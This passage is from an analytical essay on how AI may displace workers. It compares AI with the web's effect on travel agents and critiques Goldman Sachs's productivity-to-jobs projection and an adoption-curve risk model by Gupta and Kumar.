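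| Next figure | 7 per cent of travel sales, 2000 | Todd forecasts 12 per cent by 2027 |

On this measure the two technologies spread at almost the same speed. The web may have been further ahead in replacing people, because an online booking usually involved no human agent, whereas a worker who uses AI for a task is still doing the job.

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. According to *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, Zhao's Chinese-language account of an October 2026 Goldman Sachs Research note, 23 per cent of US businesses had made AI part of some routine work. Goldman thinks even this figure overstates how much they have automated, because most have not yet used AI everywhere they could.

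An average can obscure large differences between occupations, though. Developers adopted AI far faster than most other workers, so Alderson could be right about them but wrong about the workforce as a whole. A figure from the end of 2025 is also too early to reflect the spread of AI agents.

Adoption is a poor guide to when people lose their jobs. More than half of travel agents' payroll losses came between 2000 and late 2004, although they are said to have had ten years to adapt. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found the same stepwise pattern in routine work generally. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterward. If AI follows that pattern, there could be few job losses for several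 years and then a great many in a single year.

### 3. Displaced workers have somewhere to go

Travel agents lost about 69,000 payroll jobs between 2000 and 2025, while total US payroll employment grew by roughly 26 million, so the rest of the economy could easily absorb those workers. According to The News International's *AI will cost 15m US jobs* (2026), Briggs expects AI to displace about 15 million workers over a decade, which is more than 200 times as many people in less than half the time.

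Briggs's figure is still less extreme than it sounds. It comes to 1.5 million displaced workers a year, while a US government survey counted 7.4 million people displaced for any reason between 2023 and 2025, or about 2.5 million a year. If the two definitions were comparable and all 1.5 million were additional, displacement would rise by about 60 per cent. Briggs compares the scale with the technology shift of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which the labour market survived.

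New kinds of work may also appear. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites evidence that new occupations added to employment after earlier technologies, particularly when those technologies helped workers instead of automating their tasks. This is a reasonable ground for optimism about total employment, but employers may not want a fifty-year-old claims clerk for the new jobs.

The more serious difficulty is that AI affects many occupations at once. In a hypothetical economy of 100 occupations with 20 vacancies each, 250 people laid off from one occupation could apply for 1,980 vacancies elsewhere. If 250 people were laid off from each of 20 occupations, 5,000 people would compete for 1,600 vacancies in the other 80. Vacancies refill as people retire or move, so most would find work eventually, but they would wait longer and accept worse offers.

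A travel agent who left in 2002 could become a secretary or a customer service representative, but both jobs are now also exposed to AI. Petrova and colleagues cite the older example of artisan shoemakers, who could not get into comparable careers when machines displaced them in the nineteenth century. Their children's prospects suffered too, because they could no longer follow their fathers into the trade.

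The first evidence on people laid off from AI-exposed jobs is discouraging. Pierfrancesco Mei of Goldman used a survey that asks Americans what happened after they lost a job (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). People displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger people about three weeks longer.

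These workers lost exposed jobs, but not necessarily because of AI. The group would also include a bank clerk whose branch closed. The one-year figure is especially uncertain because the survey took place in January 2026, when very few people who had lost a job in 2025 had been out of it for a full year.

Conditions worsened for displaced workers in general over the same period. Among people who lost a full-time job they had held for at least three years and then found another, 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey. Slow hiring could explain this even if AI played no part, but people displaced by AI are still looking for work at a bad time.

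Mei's data don't include young people who have not yet found a first job, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the clearest employment gap among workers in their early twenties. Goldman found that more students are choosing subjects that lead to less exposed jobs, which will help them if the exposure scores are right. Students who had relied on the best-known score in 2013 would have avoided insurance and real estate, both of which grew.

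### 4. Complex, trusted work is a refuge

Travel agents are the natural test of this premise, since most who remain already sell trips that people did not want to book themselves. That work protected their jobs for most of the 2010s, when the number of travel agents on payrolls barely changed. Alderson reports that 75 per cent of cruises are still sold offline. But the latest payroll count dates from May 2025, before AI agents were common, so it can't show whether that work will still protect jobs now.

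Most of the evidence for 2026 is testimony from people with something to sell. Saltzman interviewed two agency owners at a conference in November 2026, Amy Westerman of The Curated Travel Collection and Julia Reviczky of Go Travel. Both said that relationships would keep human agents in business. Agency owners could be expected to say this, and two people at an industry event are not a representative sample of the trade. Their accounts of how they use AI are more informative.

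Westerman uses AI for administration and marketing, and to look for trends in sales reports. Her own staff answer every support request from the agency's 340 advisers. She might let an AI agent screen a stranger who enquires about a trip, but not hold the longer conversation in which a client explains what they want, because clients often ask for one thing and turn out to want another. Reviczky would also have people make the calls before departure and after the client returns. Neither was yet making full use of AI agents.

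Both owners say AI saves a great deal of time, which they spend on clients and staff. An agency could instead employ fewer advisers. If AI saves an adviser a third of her time, she can serve 50 per cent more clients, so an agency whose sales are flat needs a third fewer advisers. Travel agencies did something similar in the late 1990s, when their sales grew but their staff's total hours did not.

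Reviczky's most ambitious use of AI is an agent that is rebuilding her agency's website. She plans to let it make customised pages for advisers without a web developer. Even if travel agents find work that AI doesn't threaten, suppliers such as web developers may lose business.

It is also unclear how expensive a trip has to be before the client wants a human agent. Both owners in Saltzman's *Is A.I. Pushing Travel Advisors More Toward Luxury?* deny that agents will have to depend on rich clients. Reviczky arranges low-cost trips for a group of people on fixed incomes who live in an RV park and want to travel together. She says the group's leader could probably research the trips with AI but would rather pay someone to do it.

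Travellers' trust in AI booking is the part of the premise with the least evidence. Jordan told Mills that people become much more cautious when they commit money, and compared this with their wariness of self-driving cars. That is plausible, but it is a vendor's impression, and he gave no survey figures. Travellers were also wary of typing card numbers into websites in the 1990s, but later became comfortable doing it.

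Jordan called delays and rerouted flights the hardest part of a trip for AI to handle. If an airline cancels a flight with 200 passengers, some need new seats and others partial refunds, perhaps in several currencies and under different countries' rules. Such problems are a good reason to have a human agent. But Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant predicted in the same interview that within three years AI could foresee disruptions 48 hours ahead and arrange a response. His company sells this kind of work, so there is reason to doubt the date. Still, the prediction matters because handling disruptions is the service that is supposed to protect agents' jobs.

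People can also lose work that seems safe from AI for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. For example, a client's trust protects her travel agent less if a supplier withholds benefits from clients who use an agent. The same trade site reports that the agents' association has petitioned American Express to restore agents' access to its privileges programmes. The association says cardholders must now choose between the benefits and keeping their agent involved.

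Most importantly, the kind of work that travel agents turned to had jobs for fewer than half of them. The premise is probably true of the best-placed workers in an occupation, but it was a poor forecast for the average travel agent in 2000.

### 5. AI's abilities stay roughly fixed while jobs adjust

Booking websites improved after 2000, but customers still mainly used them to search, compare and pay. The sites could not ask a client why she wanted to go to Rome. Agents who moved into cruises and complicated trips could therefore expect to keep that work for years.

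Nobody can count on that with AI. Todd compared forecasts from 2024 and 2025 with what has happened since and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
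| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4 per cent by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
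| Large effects on total employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None by now |

The last row is the most relevant to jobs. Forecasters badly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they were right that it would not change employment much by late 2026. Todd correctly expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

This is close to what Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would predict. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that people and organisations set the pace of change more than AI's capabilities do. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats even the internet as a "normal" technology in this sense.

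The three researchers expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they are sometimes taken for sceptics about AI progress. So neither they nor Todd would defend the fifth premise as it stands. They replace it with the claim that capabilities can grow fast without jobs changing at the same speed.

The substitute fits the employment data so far, as well as Todd's table, where the largest surprises are on tests with a definite right answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Planning a honeymoon is also open-ended, though much easier than research.

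But slow organisations protect jobs only where the employer is the one who has to change. Travel agencies lost their sales without changing anything, because their customers started booking online. Similarly, if a company takes five years to redesign its call centre, its customers may be using AI agents that don't need to call it within two.

AI's rising ability also makes it harder to retrain. A travel agent who spent two years learning the cruise business around 2000 could then do work that websites still couldn't. Someone who retrains today has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time she finishes, and recent guesses have mostly been too low.

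### Goldman's step from productivity to jobs

Every projection of AI job loss has to estimate a number of workers from some feature of the technology. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, points out that economists struggle to do this even in hindsight. Studies of industrial robots have reached opposite conclusions about employment, and researchers still dispute how many job losses were due to trade with China.

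In its note of 22 October 2026, Goldman uses productivity to extend the evidence from earlier technologies to AI. The bank assumes that AI will eventually raise output per worker by 15 per cent, then scales that figure by multipliers, given by Zhao, that reflect what happened after earlier technological gains.

| Effect | For each 1 per cent gain in productivity | For a 15 per cent gain |
|---|---|---|
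| People leaving their jobs, cumulative | +0.5 to 0.6 points | 7.5 to 9 per cent of workers |
| Hiring | −0.2 points | 3 per cent lower employment |
| Unemployment rate at its peak | +0.3 to 0.4 points, fading after about two years | 4.5 to 6 points if the gain came all at once |

This is the source of the headline figure of "up to 9 per cent", or one worker in 11. It counts people who leave a job during the transition, many of whom would soon find another, so it does not mean that employment will be 9 per cent lower.

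The last row depends heavily on how fast the gain arrives. If the 15 per cent came evenly over ten years, each year's gain would raise unemployment by about half a percentage point. Each effect fades after about two years, so unemployment would probably never be much more than a point higher than otherwise. If the same total gain came in two years, unemployment could rise as much as in a severe recession.

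The estimate has risen quickly. In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong put displacement at 6 to 7 per cent, with a range from 3 to 14. They assumed the same 15 per cent gain in productivity, so the estimate rose because Goldman changed how it calculates job losses from productivity gains. The new figure is still well inside the old range, which better reflects how uncertain these estimates are.

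Briggs also looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, among them typists, telephone operators, photo processors and travel agents. On average they lost about 25 per cent of their jobs within five years, and photo processors lost nearly 60 per cent. For every extra percentage point on the national unemployment rate, employment in these occupations fell by a further 4 per cent, so a recession that raised unemployment by three points would bring the average loss to about 37 per cent.

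Goldman rightly presents this sample as close to an upper limit for the jobs AI affects most. It leaves out estate agents, insurance agents, stockbrokers and loan officers, all of whom the web also exposed. Across the six test occupations, which include the survivors, employment has risen by an average of 27 per cent since about 2000. That average covers a much longer period, and a change of definition inflates the figure for stockbrokers, but the average rise would still be 13 per cent if the number of stockbrokers had not grown at all.

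### A projection based on AI agents

Gupta and Kumar's projection starts from exposure. They multiply an occupation's exposure to AI agents by the share of employers assumed to have adopted them. Adoption in a region follows an S-shaped curve:

adoption = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k* × (year − midpoint)))

where *L* is the highest level adoption will reach and *k* is how steeply it climbs. A score of 0.35 or more counts as moderate risk and 0.65 or more as high risk.

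Securities sales agents, or stockbrokers, are among the 20 highest-scoring occupations. Their published scores imply an exposure of about 0.50 before accounting for adoption. The formula gives adoption of 0.84 in San Francisco in 2027, so stockbrokers there score 0.42, a moderate risk. Stockbrokers in New York do the same work, but the city's assumed adoption curve reaches only 0.69 by 2030, so they score just under 0.35, a low risk.

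The study does not convert its scores into job losses. A score of 0.42 does not mean that 42 per cent of stockbrokers will lose their jobs, and no occupation reaches the high-risk level by 2030. Gupta and Kumar expect pressure across many information jobs rather than the collapse of any single one. Credit analysts and judges share the top score, although Gupta and Kumar say that judges have constitutional protections the score leaves out.

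The results depend almost entirely on how steep the adoption curve is. The projected share of San Francisco occupations at moderate risk in 2027 is 2.5 per cent in the slow scenario and 87.3 per cent in the fast one. Even the slow scenario may be too fast, because the steepness parameter, *k*, is 0.40 in that scenario and 0.85 in the main projection, but only about 0.14 in a curve fitted to actual job advertisements.

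If the formula used 0.14 and nothing else changed, the highest-scoring occupation would reach only about 0.33 in 2030, and the share of occupations at moderate risk would fall from 93 per cent to zero. Job advertisements may lag behind what companies are doing, so 0.14 could be too low. But because changing this one uncertain number can move the result from nearly every occupation to none, the projection is best read as a claim about AI adoption.

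### What the web-era record would change

Both projections need much wider ranges for single occupations. Among six occupations that all faced online competition, changes in employment ranged from a 56 per cent fall to an 82 per cent rise. Even a forecaster who knew the average in advance would have been wrong about travel agents by 83 percentage points. Exposure scores would not have narrowed the range much. The Chicago Fed grouped occupations by Frey and Osborne's computerisation probability and found that between 2019 and 2024 employment rose by 1.9 per cent in the low-risk group, fell by 6.3 per cent in the moderate-risk group and fell by 2.6 per cent in the high-risk group. The scores separated the low-risk group from the other two but ranked those two in the wrong order.

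A projection should also consider who controls the sale. For each occupation, a forecaster could ask who pays for the work, whether the payer can get the same result without the worker, and who can keep AI out. No supplier can abolish a stockbroker's fee, but his clients could decide that an AI adviser is good enough. The law keeps AI from replacing judges. An airline that bars AI agents protects human travel agents only as long as the ban suits the airline. The answers would show which exposed occupations could lose their income suddenly, though they won't produce a percentage.

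Hiring and layoffs need separate estimates. Goldman found that past technologies reduced employment mainly through people leaving jobs. The rate at which people left rose in 19 of its 25 occupations, by 3.8 points a year on average, while hiring fell in 13, by 0.7 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that with AI so far, employers have instead hired fewer young people and kept their existing staff. The two findings may describe different stages, since travel agencies held back on hiring in the late 1990s and then laid people off in 2002.

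Recent layoff announcements are consistent with an early stage. Employers blamed AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about 13,000 a month. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports only about 1,200 for October, though the two counts may not be comparable. Dong told clients that AI's effect on the labour market had become more visible in recent months, which could still be true if the effect is mostly on hiring. The announcements also depend on what employers choose to say, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales.

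Whether an occupation shrinks through reduced hiring or through layoffs determines who bears the loss. A tenth of travel agents leave the occupation each year. At that rate, an occupation can shrink by 25 per cent over five years without layoffs if employers fill fewer than half of the vacancies. People looking for a first job then bear nearly all of the loss. If the whole fall comes in one recession year, employers must lay off 15 per cent of their staff even if they hire nobody, and more of the loss falls on experienced workers, who take longest to find another job.
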